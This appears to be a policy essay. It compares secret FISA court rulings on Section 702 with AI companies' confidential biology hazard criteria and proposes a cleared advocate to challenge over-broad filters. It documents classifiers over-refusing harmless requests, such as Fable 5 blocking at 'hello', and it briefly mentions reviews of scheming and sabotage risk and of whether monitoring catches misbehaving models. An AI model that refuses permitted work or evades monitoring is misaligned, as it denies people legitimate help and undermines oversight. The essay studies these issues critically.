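Congress then extended the section briefly, to 30 April. On that day Wyden offered to support another three weeks if the government released the opinion. He argued that the law already required publication and that officials could still black out sources and methods, as they had with earlier rulings. Cotton objected, saying the talks were complex and highly classified, needed more than three weeks, and could not be held by phone during a recess (Congressional Record, 2026). Later that day the Senate passed an extension to 12 June. In return, Cotton and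 Warner agreed to a letter, which Wyden read aloud, asking for release within fifteen days (Congressional Record, *Amending the FISA Amendments Act of 2008*, 2026). The government had released nothing by 15 May.

Wyden (2026) told his colleagues on 3 June that he had described the court's findings in a classified letter, which they and their cleared staff could read at Senate Security, the office where senators view classified documents. This was an improvement on 2011, when many members of Congress voted to renew Section 215 without knowing how the court had interpreted it. But a senator who read the letter could not quote it in debate, show it to an outside expert or use it to explain her vote to constituents.

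The House rejected another short extension on 11 June by 198 to 218, and Section 702 lapsed the next day. President Trump had made Bill Pulte, a housing regulator, acting Director of National Intelligence, and Democrats had refused to support an extension while he stayed in the post. It would therefore be wrong to credit the secret ruling with the lapse.

Collection has continued despite the lapse because a transitional provision keeps the court's approval in force until March 2027. Companies that refuse a directive can still face contempt proceedings. The Congressional Research Service notes that the FISA court upheld a similar arrangement in 2008, after the stopgap law of 2007 expired. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, testified in November that the lapse had not substantially reduced collection, according to Banner and Backbone. He still wanted a prompt renewal in case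 internet companies began to refuse directives.

As a result, the unpublished order matters more than an ordinary yearly approval would. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group in Washington, calls it "the only legal document keeping the surveillance program alive". That is a slight exaggeration, because the provision that keeps old orders in force is public. But the public cannot read the conditions under which the agencies now operate.

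### After the deadline

In July Todd Blanche, then acting Attorney General, told the Senate Judiciary Committee in writing that he expected the opinion to come out "in advance of the statutory deadline". Counting from the day of the ruling, the 180-day deadline fell on 13 September. The government published neither the opinion nor a summary.

Even if the 180 days run from the start of the officials' review, as they might argue, the time ran out by the end of October. The letter from Cotton and Warner described the review as already under way by the beginning of May.

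Senators Wyden and Schiff wrote to Clayton and Blanche on 26 October to demand the opinion and, by 6 November, a written explanation naming the officials responsible for the delay. EPIC had already requested the opinion under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 October. The intelligence director's office agreed within about a week to handle the request quickly, but then did not answer two emails asking about its progress, according to Rijo (2026), *US surveillance ruling 72 days overdue for release, privacy group EPIC sues*. EPIC sued in the federal trial court in Washington on 24 November.

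The government has given no public reason for missing the deadline, and the White House, the intelligence director's office and the Justice Department did not respond to *Wired*'s questions. It has argued publicly that the programme is valuable and that the FBI now follows the rules. In a fact sheet dated eight days after the ruling, it put the FBI's compliance on searches for Americans at 98.9%. *Wired* found that none of the seven fact sheets the government issued that month mentioned the court's findings. The Justice Department's inspector general had reported a similar figure, 98.6%, for the year to April 2025. He also found that the FBI's audit office was short of staff, and would not conclude that its problems were "entirely in the past". Neither percentage would be very reassuring if the agencies had left the filtered searches out of the total.

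It is reasonable to argue for waiting while an appeal is pending, because a reader could mistake a ruling for settled law shortly before a higher court reverses it. The government also waited with Judge Boasberg's 2018 ruling on the FBI's searches, which it published only in October 2019, after losing the appeal. But Congress has since set a time limit for publication, with no exception for appeals. If the filters are a sensitive method, officials can publish a summary instead. A foreign spy would learn very little from the principle that picking out one American's messages counts as searching for that person, and newspapers have already printed it.

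By 4 December the order was still unpublished and Congress had not renewed the law, though the Attorney General, the intelligence director and the head of the CIA had asked it to in November. The annual defence bill offered the best chance of renewal, but Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026) reported that some senior legislators feared the bill might fail, for the first time in decades, because of disagreements over its cost and the war with Iran. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, who favours renewal, warned the administration that the next Congress would pass "a very different 702".

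### Another interpretation, which may not come from a court

Wyden told the Senate that several administrations have relied on a secret interpretation of Section 702, separate from the March opinion, that directly affects Americans' privacy. He said the Director of National Intelligence had turned down his request to make it public. *Sen. Wyden Warns of Another Section 702 Abuse* (Schneier, 2026) quotes his prediction that people "will be stunned that it took so long" to declassify. Wyden gave a similar warning about Section 215 in 2011, and he was right. That is a reason to take him seriously, but the public still can't learn from his warning what the interpretation is.

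He has not said publicly whether a judge approved it. If one did after June 2015, the duty to publish should apply. If government lawyers adopted it on their own, there would be no court opinion to release. No amicus would have had a chance to argue against it either, because cleared advocates can take part only when the government brings its interpretation to a judge.

### Who can use a secret ruling

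Secret rulings do have effects. If the reports are right, a judge ordered three intelligence agencies to change their software, and they must comply unless they win their appeal. An amicus can help bring about such an order long before the public hears of it. In the spring of 2026, The Volokh Conspiracy described limits on what the NSA may pass on about Americans when it helps to vet foreign travellers. The court had imposed them after an amicus raised the risk of revealing Americans' identities. The public learned this from the Oversight Board's staff report, and only in part, because the classified details made that section of the report hard to follow.

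The article's author thought those limits might be too strict. If an intelligence file tied a traveller to an American drug smuggler, he wanted border officials to have the American's name. His point is sensible, but nobody outside the government can properly assess it without reading the court's reasons. Secrecy hinders people who think a ruling protects privacy too much as well as those who think it protects it too little.

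Most people who might want to use a ruling are outside the courtroom. A defence lawyer could cite the March opinion if the FBI had found her client's messages with a filter. A judge in an ordinary criminal case could compare its reasoning with the Second Circuit's. A company deciding whether to contest a directive would want to know what the FISA court had found, and legislators drafting a warrant rule would need to know whether their definition of a search covered the filters. An amicus can't do any of this for them, because she has to keep the ruling secret too.

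## Confidential hazard criteria for AI systems and who checks them now

An AI company writes the rule on which biology is too dangerous for its model to discuss, builds the filter that applies the rule and hears the complaints. The FISA court has at least some separation of roles, since its judges do not write the applications they rule on. The company's hazard criteria are not secret law in the strict sense, because no state enforces them and a customer can try another company's model. But a scientist whose question the filter blocks is in a similar position to Yahoo's lawyers, because she loses under rules that only the other side has read.

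### Four places to draw the line

A company can start before training by removing dangerous documents from the model's training data. It usually does this with an automatic filter, and the criteria are the search terms or sample documents that determine what the filter removes. OpenAI disclosed in the model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, that it had reused an earlier model's filters for hazardous biological and other weapons-related material. It did not publish the filters. Outsiders also know little about the data before filtering. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* gives the company a score of zero on disclosing how it acquired the training data for two of its 2025 models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI had named only broad sources, such as the public internet, partners and users.

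A mistake at this stage is hard to notice because it leaves gaps in the model's knowledge rather than causing refusals. A biologist who gets a poor answer may blame the model's general ability. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) reports that over 100 scientists have called for tighter controls on the sensitive biological data that developers use for training, so the filters could soon remove more.

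Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a model they have already trained, which researchers call unlearning. They need examples of what the model should forget. In 2024 Li and colleagues published the WMDP benchmark, a set of more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions for measuring how well unlearning works. They left out questions they considered too sensitive, so the public ones are a stand-in for the dangerous knowledge. Outsiders can use them to compare unlearning methods, but not to find out which knowledge a particular company considers too dangerous.

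Far more is public about classifiers, the smaller AI systems that check requests and answers while someone is using the model. Anthropic's version starts from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what to block and allow. Its staff use the rules to produce training examples for the classifier. The trained classifier scores each request or answer, and someone has to decide how high a score should trigger a block.

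In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tried many combinations of thresholds and kept the one that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits on false positives. The classifiers could add at most 0.5% to the false-positive rate on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. The limit was 5% for single questions from the same collection, and an extra 5% for OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful. Readers can therefore learn how many false positives the researchers would accept, but not which rules cause them, because Anthropic doesn't publish the full rules it uses in its products.

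*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later design with two stages. If the first stage, which uses little compute, flags an exchange, a stronger check examines it before the system refuses. The first stage can therefore flag many more exchanges without the system blocking them all.

OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent (2025) describes a similar system, in which a fast filter picks out biology content and a slower model classifies whether it is hazardous. The company applies extra safeguards to models it rates "High" for biological and chemical risk. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives that rating to all three models in the family, including the cheapest.

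These ratings depend on tests of what a model can do, and here too only some of the material is public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has published a description of its Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists with internet access average 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. But Epoch AI, a research group, found that outsiders lack the information to interpret most of the unpublished tests. Companies may also act before the tests give a clear result, as Anthropic (2025) did when it switched on its stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution.

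Finally, developers can draw the line between users. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use its main models for legitimate biology, and asks about the organisations and their plans. GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-sciences research, has separate access rules. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 for selected business customers and opened it to eligible organisations worldwide on 11 September, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). Axios reports that OpenAI wanted these organisations, among other things, to do work that improves human health and to have strong security controls.

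Anthropic likewise exempts some users from its classifiers after checking by hand that their organisation is legitimate, follows its policies and keeps information secure. It also runs a verification programme that gives life scientists more permissive safeguards on several models.

The companies publish what they consider but not the standard an applicant must meet, so applicants know what to send but can only guess at the result. A biologist working alone would probably find it hardest to qualify, because most of these programmes are for organisations.

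### What a published list would give away

A complete list of blocked topics would help someone who wanted to build a biological weapon. If specialists had written it well, the list would show which steps matter most, and any gaps would show which requests the filter lets through. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a general version of this argument, that some of the company's safety information could be "useful to malicious actors".

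Some evidence suggests that such people are trying. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* describes suspicious use that included gain-of-function research, which gives a pathogen new abilities, at a military institution. Anthropic did not know whether the work was meant for weapons. It argues for broad rules partly because of this uncertainty, since a request from a weapons programme can look exactly like one from a vaccine laboratory.

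The argument for secrecy is much stronger for details than for general rules. Suppose a company sends every question about growing viruses to a weaker model, even questions about harmless viruses. Publishing that rule would tell a misuser little except to expect a refusal, and it would let a virologist see why her question had failed and argue that the rule was too broad. But a rule that named one crucial laboratory step could help a misuser, so that detail might have to be withheld, just as the name of a city might have to be blacked out in a FISA opinion.

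Anthropic already publishes some general rules of this kind. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) lists virology, toxicology and molecular design among the subjects that Claude Fable 5 still passes to a less capable model. The list helps biologists choose a model, but "virology" covers both a school lesson and a weapons programme, and the rules that separate the two are not public.

Companies also keep secrets from their competitors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", a different worry from bioweapons. An outsider who asks for a biology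 rule and gets nothing can't easily tell which worry is the reason.

### Harmless questions that the filters block

Sharma and colleagues measured false positives on 5,000 conversations sampled at random from free and paying users of Claude.ai. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, the smallest increase among the safeguards they compared.

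But few chatbot users are biologists. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 conversations had been about laboratory biology and the classifier had wrongly refused 15 of them. The overall refusal rate would have risen by only 0.3 percentage points, even though the biologists would have lost 30% of their conversations. The researchers partly addressed this by also testing the classifiers on everyday chemistry questions and scientific text, but a virologist would need to know the wrongful refusal rate for questions like hers.

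In a May 2025 report, Anthropic described its classifiers as blocking "a narrow class of harmful information". It took a much broader approach with Fable 5, which it said it launched in June 2026 with "almost all biology queries blocked". When a classifier fires, a weaker model handles the request. Anthropic expected many false positives and accepted them because the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter.

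Some of the blocks had no visible connection to biology. Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, reported that the filter fired at the start of essentially every session on his account, including one where he had typed only "hello!". *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* quotes his bug report and lists others. His report is good evidence of a fault but doesn't show how common the fault was, since people file bug reports when something goes wrong. It also shows how little users can learn about why they were blocked. Famulare could tell that the session contained no biology, but he couldn't find out whether a rule, his account or a bug had caused the block.

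By August the over-blocking had become a running joke, according to The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’*. Anthropic then rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless uses, retrained it and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks in its own tests. People asking about lab results or symptoms should notice the difference, but professional biologists may not, because Anthropic still blocks research it considers dual-use (useful for both good and harmful purposes) and, as a "safety margin", some requests that are very likely harmless.

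The 85% figure measures the drop in the number of fallbacks, so it doesn't show whether the rule is now carefully drawn. If fallbacks fell from 1,000 to 150, the remaining 150 might be nearly all dangerous requests or nearly all homework questions from students. To find out, someone would have to read a sample of them alongside the rules.

OpenAI has received less public criticism over biology in 2026, but its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* similarly concedes that the company's standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers" doing beneficial work. It does not say how many researchers are affected.

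These users at least knew that something had stopped them, but Fable 5 also launched with a restriction on AI research that users could not see. After protests, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make the restriction visible and that "we made the wrong tradeoff". Telling users when a filter has affected their answer seems the least a company should do, because people can't contest a rule they don't know was applied, and the notice reveals very little about the confidential criteria.

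The opposite kind of mistake is just as hard to see from outside. Even careful rules give no protection in conversations where the filter is off. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* draws on the company's August 2026 risk report, which disclosed that the gap had lasted eleven months.

### Testers who look for holes

Government institutes do some of the most thorough outside testing. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) each examined several versions of Anthropic's classifiers and found weaknesses that Anthropic then fixed. The institutes' staff know things about weapons and intelligence that a company may not. Testing on this scale needs some inside knowledge of the safeguards, but no one has publicly confirmed that either institute reviewed the complete rules for biology.

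The testers' task was to find dangerous requests that got through the filter. When a tester finds and reports one, the company tightens the filter. Nobody in that exercise is assigned to look for harmless requests that the filter blocked. Over time this could steadily broaden the criteria, even if everyone does their work well.

Private evaluators under contract have mostly had a similar role. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes their work as confirming or adding evidence to the company's claims about a model's capabilities and safeguards. They have also had less freedom to publish. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published.

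Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, find that outside evaluators often get limited access to the model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but, they note, doesn't define the term. A company could meet that requirement without disclosing its blocking rules.

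### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to go further by embedding evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. More than 100 researchers and others then signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, to have no other significant business with the company, and to be free to report disagreements with its staff.

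Anthropic has come closer to keeping its promise. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR staff have offices, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly question a redaction without revealing what it covers. METR could presumably ask to read the biology rules, though its first published assessment under this arrangement was about AI research. METR can't see customer data, which would make it hard to judge how many ordinary users the filters wrongly block.

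SecureBio is the obvious candidate to review biology rules, but it has much less access. Reuters puts it in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. In a risk report, the company explains why it thinks its safeguards are adequate. Reviewing the report is useful, but its account of the danger can be correct even if the filter it relies on blocks far too much. Anthropic has said it may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after the review.

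Anthropic's other partner is the consulting firm Accenture, whose work will include testing safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Training enough evaluators may require that much, but the investment is hard to reconcile with the Forum's condition about other business. Anthropic acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report.

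In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its first four assessors. They will mainly study whether models behave as the company intends and whether its monitoring would catch models that don't. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes each assignment, and none is about biology.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. A team of six will spend four months inside OpenAI and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal, according to the terms Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.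 Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats Apollo's right to describe its own limits as essential. Apollo is better placed in this respect than a FISA amicus, who can't tell the public that the government withheld a document from her.

Critics think the arrangement falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may interview. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees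 and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz also thinks OpenAI has not kept the promise, but welcomes the programme because nobody forced the company to start it.

### Auditors under the accord and in Illinois

On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), they pledged, among other things, to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. The pledge is voluntary, and NPR found that evaluators still lack uniform rules and have much less power than the companies they assess. OpenAI counts its four assessors towards the pledge, so the accord's auditor may often be one the company had already chosen for other reasons.

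Illinois will require audits of AI developers from 2028. Because the audits will be a legal duty, a company can't quietly drop them as it could a pledge. But no one has yet carried out such an audit, and it will take a few to learn how closely auditors examine the rules for blocking biology content.

| Outside check | Can the reviewer see the biology criteria? | Must the reviewer argue against them? | Can the reviewer publish? |
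|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK government institutes | They tested the classifiers; no public confirmation that they saw the full rules | No, they look for dangerous requests that get through | No public evidence of a right to publish without the company's agreement |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | It reviews the risk report's chapter; no public evidence on the rules | No public evidence of such a duty | With Anthropic's approval |
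| METR at Anthropic | Possibly, through its wide internal access | No public evidence of such a duty | Yes, with redactions it can question |
| OpenAI's four assessors | No public evidence; their assignments are on other subjects | No | Terms differ; Apollo can, with redactions |
| Auditor under the White House accord | Depends on each company's arrangements | No public evidence of such a duty | Depends on each company's arrangements |
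| Illinois audits | None before 2028 | None before 2028 | None before 2028 |

The table's middle column is empty. Evaluators may well criticise a rule they think is too broad, but they are usually asked to assess risk, and the Forum asks them in its letter to be scientifically objective. The FISA court's staff lawyers have a similar duty to be fair, yet the phone-records programme passed their review for seven years.

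The criteria came closest to having an opponent when Anthropic rewrote the Fable 5 rules and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes. Some outsiders have therefore evidently seen at least part of what the filter blocks, but Anthropic has not said publicly who they were, whether any of them wanted toxicology opened to researchers, or what it told those whose advice it rejected.

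## How a security-cleared advocate could review AI hazard criteria

When an AI company's filter blocks a scientist, nobody inside the company has the job of arguing for her. Nobody seems to have publicly proposed a security-cleared advocate for this role, so the case for one rests on an analogy with the FISA court. The nearest proposals come from people who study the government's secret use of AI and people who review AI companies' safety claims.

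### The nearest proposals

In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), the law professor Ashley Deeks argued that some outsiders can challenge the US government over its secret operations without leaking them. She meant technology companies, US states and foreign allies, which have information or control equipment that the government needs. She conceded that they can act as a check only while the government needs their cooperation. This would be a bigger problem for an advocate for scientists, because an AI company doesn't need the advocate's cooperation to run its filters.

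Deeks's later book is about AI that national security agencies use in secret. She calls this a "double black box" because secrecy hides the decision and the AI system's workings are hard to understand even from inside. In Just Security's *The Double Black Box*, she warns that working in secret encourages sloppiness and groupthink, and that outsiders with a different mission help counter both. The same reasoning supports having an advocate inside an AI company. Patel's (2025) review of the book, *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, describes its proposal for an expert board with access to classified material, possibly modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. But Deeks wants to control what the government does with AI, not what a company lets its customers ask, which is the purpose of hazard criteria.

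A related proposal concerns rules that AI companies themselves can't read. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a group led by the NSA to design a voluntary review of advanced models before their release, and the White House then kept the resulting framework secret. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, accepts that some of the tests should stay classified. But she wants the government to publish what makes a model subject to review, give the developer written reasons, allow an appeal to another authority and release yearly statistics. A scientist blocked by an AI company's hazard criteria could ask the company for much the same.

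*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes the most similar method. Google DeepMind had published an argument that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model was incapable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers looked for weak steps and wrote "counter-cases", which are structured arguments for the opposite conclusion. One step relied on the assumption that people under ordinary workplace oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers answered with the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers although nobody had hidden anything. They were arguing that the company had been too confident about safety, but an advocate for scientists could use the same method to argue that a rule is too strict.

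### What could replace the judge and the statute

A private developer has no judge, no statute to interpret and no duty to declassify anything, so each part of the FISA arrangement would need a substitute.

| Part | FISA court | Possible substitute at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A federal judge | A trust or certifier independent of the managers who launch the model |
| What text they apply | The statute and the Fourth Amendment | A published standard for what to block |
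| What triggers review | Usually, a question the judge thinks novel or significant | A measured rise in blocked biology requests |
| Who picks the advocate | The two courts' presiding judges | The independent body, from names that scientific societies suggest |
| What the advocate sees | The application and whatever else the judge thinks relevant | The full rules, test results and a sample of blocked requests |
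| Whether an appeal exists | Only if the judge refers a question | A right to take the dispute to the company's board |
| What the public gets | A redacted opinion or an official summary | A summary, with narrow grounds for redaction |

The judge is the hardest part to replace. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how the company manages catastrophic risks, the chief executive and another senior officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. This is a little like letting the FBI director approve FISA applications. According to Anthropic, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside its management, can demand an outside review of a risk report and must approve the reviewers. The trust could plausibly hear disputes over biology rules too, but it may be reluctant to. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that the trust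 had not asked for a review of the August 2026 report.

Ball (2025) proposes private certifiers that the government would authorise and oversee. Developers that chose to join would gain protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. The scheme would suit biology filters, though he did not design it for them. A company that fears a lawsuit over a weapon, but not over a vaccine project it delayed, has a reason to block too much. A certifier could also apply one standard to several companies, and a company that left after losing an argument would give up its legal protection.

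*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) goes further and suggests that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over a single national AI project. This board would be the most like a court, but it would need a new law.

A government agency could decide instead, but it might keep its own rules secret too. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) announced a lawsuit to obtain the White House framework. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, including a seven-page document that appears to be the framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The White House had argued that some tests might involve classified information. But a spokesperson said that "just because things are unclassified, that doesn't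 mean we are going to broadcast them", as TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* reports. An advocate before such an agency might have to argue about the agency's secret rules as well as the confidential hazard criteria.

For now, a trust like Anthropic's is the most practical choice, because a company could set one up without waiting for Congress. Ball's certifiers would be better in the long run because they would not owe their position to the company.

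Whoever decides, the advocate needs a written standard to argue from. Anthropic promises in its policy to keep its classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, and a safety tester can hold the company to that. An advocate could do likewise if the policy also set a maximum share of legitimate biology requests that the classifiers may block.

SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* could also serve as the public text for such a review. It sorts biology requests into those a model should refuse to everyone, those it should answer only for verified researchers, and those it should always answer. If a company adopted these categories, an advocate could argue that a particular rule had put ordinary virology in the wrong one. The dispute would be about what a public text means, much like the one over "relevant" in Section 215, except that the company could rewrite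 its text the day after losing.

### When the advocate comes in, and what she gets

FISA amici depend on a judge noticing that a question is new. A filter makes new questions harder to notice, because it applies the same rule thousands of times a day and no single refusal looks important. Patel raises a similar problem with Deeks's idea of reporting government AI to Congress, arguing that such schemes are designed for separate, identifiable actions, but an AI system may run all the time.

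Anthropic must arrange an outside review of a risk report if its trust asks for one. Otherwise, it must do so only if the report covers a model that could replace all the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress, and the public version also omits so much that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusion. A bad biology rule might meet neither condition. A numerical trigger would work better. For instance, a review could start whenever a change is likely to raise the share of biology requests the filter blocks by more than a tenth. The launch of Claude Fable 5, with nearly all biology requests blocked, would have easily met that test.

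Outsiders could sometimes notice such a change themselves. In about three months of testing, SecureBio found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had begun refusing hazardous prompts almost 30% more often.

Anthropic's rules for choosing reviewers would partly work for choosing an advocate. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the people doing the work can't have family or romantic ties to its staff. Reviewers must also have experience in testing AI models for dangerous abilities. An advocate would need to know more than a reviewer about how laboratories work, but her opinions about the outcome would matter less. For example, a virologist who thinks the filters are too strict might be a good advocate, even though she would be a poor neutral reviewer.

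Reviewers have had the most access when assessing sabotage risk, the danger that a model might undermine its developer's work or contribute to a later catastrophe. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample data from its tests, and let METR interview key employees. An earlier version of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant problems. The final version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones, partly because Anthropic had revised its report in response. METR's later *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for that review.

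The six reviewers of DeepMind's argument had much less information. They worked mainly from published papers and could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few AI teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. DeepMind's paper also didn't define "severe harm", so they supplied their own definition. An advocate who had only a general description of a biology rule would probably waste much of her time in the same way.

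She would also need to read some of the requests the filter had blocked, which are other people's private conversations. The company could remove names and other identifying details, or ask blocked scientists whether they want their requests included. If asked, the scientists could also explain what they had been trying to do, which no FISA target can do for an amicus.

An appeal would be easier to arrange than in the FISA court, because Article III limits who can bring a case before a federal judge, but a company can give an advocate a right of appeal in a contract. The board could still side with the managers every time, and the advocate could then only disagree publicly. METR (2026), for example, agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6's own misbehaviour was very low, but said publicly that several of the supporting claims were weak.

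Anthropic lets its outside reviewers publish anything that isn't confidential and comment on its redactions, and an advocate should have at least these rights. Her contract could also allow redactions only to protect public safety or personal privacy, so that the company couldn't hide an embarrassing rule by calling it a trade secret. It should let her publish her own summary if the company misses a deadline, because the government's handling of the March 2026 opinion showed that a deadline achieves little without a penalty.

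### Two rules for a million requests

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose customers send a company 1,000,000 biology requests in a month, and 100 of them are dangerous. The company's staff are choosing between two rules for its filter.

| | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 95 | 90 |
| Dangerous requests missed | 5 | 10 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 2% | 0.5% |
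| Harmless requests blocked | About 20,000 | About 5,000 |
| Dangerous share of everything blocked | About 1 in 210 | About 1 in 57 |

The staff prefer Rule A. The advocate argues for Rule B, which would block about 15,000 fewer harmless requests and still catch 90% of the dangerous ones. Rule A blocks about 3,000 more harmless requests for each extra dangerous one it catches. She adds that most of these harmless requests come from people who work on viruses and toxins, some of whom may find the model useless.

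The staff answer that Rule B doubles the number of misses, from five to ten. Her figure of 90% and their doubling describe the same difference, so a decision-maker who heard only one side might easily misjudge its size. The staff also point out that people with bad intentions adapt, so a gap that let through five more requests this month might let through more once someone finds it.

Neither side can win by counting errors alone, because blocking a student and missing a weapon-maker do different amounts of harm. If a wrongful block costs someone $20 of working time, Rule A's extra blocks cost $300,000, or $60,000 for each extra dangerous request it catches. Rule A is then better if a miss does more than $60,000 of harm on average.

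That threshold is easier to reach than it sounds. One measure of a severe incident used by the reviewers of DeepMind's argument was losses above $1 billion. If missed requests did harm only by leading to disasters of that size, Rule A would be worth its cost as long as more than about one miss in 17,000 led to one. But $20 may be far too low an estimate of the average cost of a wrongful block. If one wrongful block in a thousand also delayed a project at a cost of $100,000, the average would rise to $120 and the threshold to about one miss in 2,800. Nobody knows the true odds, so the advocate should ask to read the five requests that Rule A catches and Rule B misses. If the answers to all five could be found in any good library, her case is strong. If one is a request for help with the hardest part of making a weapon, she should probably give up on Rule B for the general public.

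She might also argue that a refusal achieves little if another company's model will answer. SecureBio estimates that openly downloadable models are about four months behind the most capable closed ones, and found that even the most careful open model refused fewer than half of its hazardous prompts. The staff could reply that a four-month gap still matters for the newest model, and that every company could use the same argument to loosen its own filter.

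A compromise is possible if the company can tell its users apart. Suppose verified researchers sent 9,000 of the 15,000 harmless requests and none of the five dangerous ones. The company could apply Rule B to those researchers and Rule A to everyone else, which would unblock 9,000 harmless requests without missing any additional dangerous ones. The staff would want to know how reliable the verification is, and the advocate would want to know whether a scientist working alone or at a small university could pass it.

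Afterwards the company could publish a summary like this one:

> An advocate asked us to narrow a rule on one area of biology. In our tests, the narrower rule blocked about three-quarters fewer harmless requests but missed dangerous ones more often. We have adopted the narrower rule for verified researchers and kept the broader one for everyone else. The advocate also wanted the narrower rule for university students, but we disagreed. We will test both rules again within six months.

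A blocked scientist would learn from this summary that someone had argued her side, that verification would help her and that students had lost. It doesn't reveal the topic, the wording of either rule or how many dangerous requests got through. The company could also safely give the totals for harmless requests, 20,000 and 5,000. It would have more reason to withhold the exact number of dangerous requests that got through, because a misuser could use it to estimate his chances.

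### Trying the rules out first

Hazard criteria could be easier to review than a legal interpretation, because an AI company can run two rules on the same requests before it adopts either. A judge can't rerun the surveillance of Carter Page with an accurate application to see what would have changed.

The tests need both a random sample of requests and a set of dangerous requests written deliberately by someone with the right expertise. In the invented example, a random sample of 10,000 requests would show how often each rule blocks harmless ones, since Rule A would block about 200 and Rule B about 50. But on average only one of the 10,000 would be dangerous, so the sample would show almost nothing about how often each rule misses dangerous requests.

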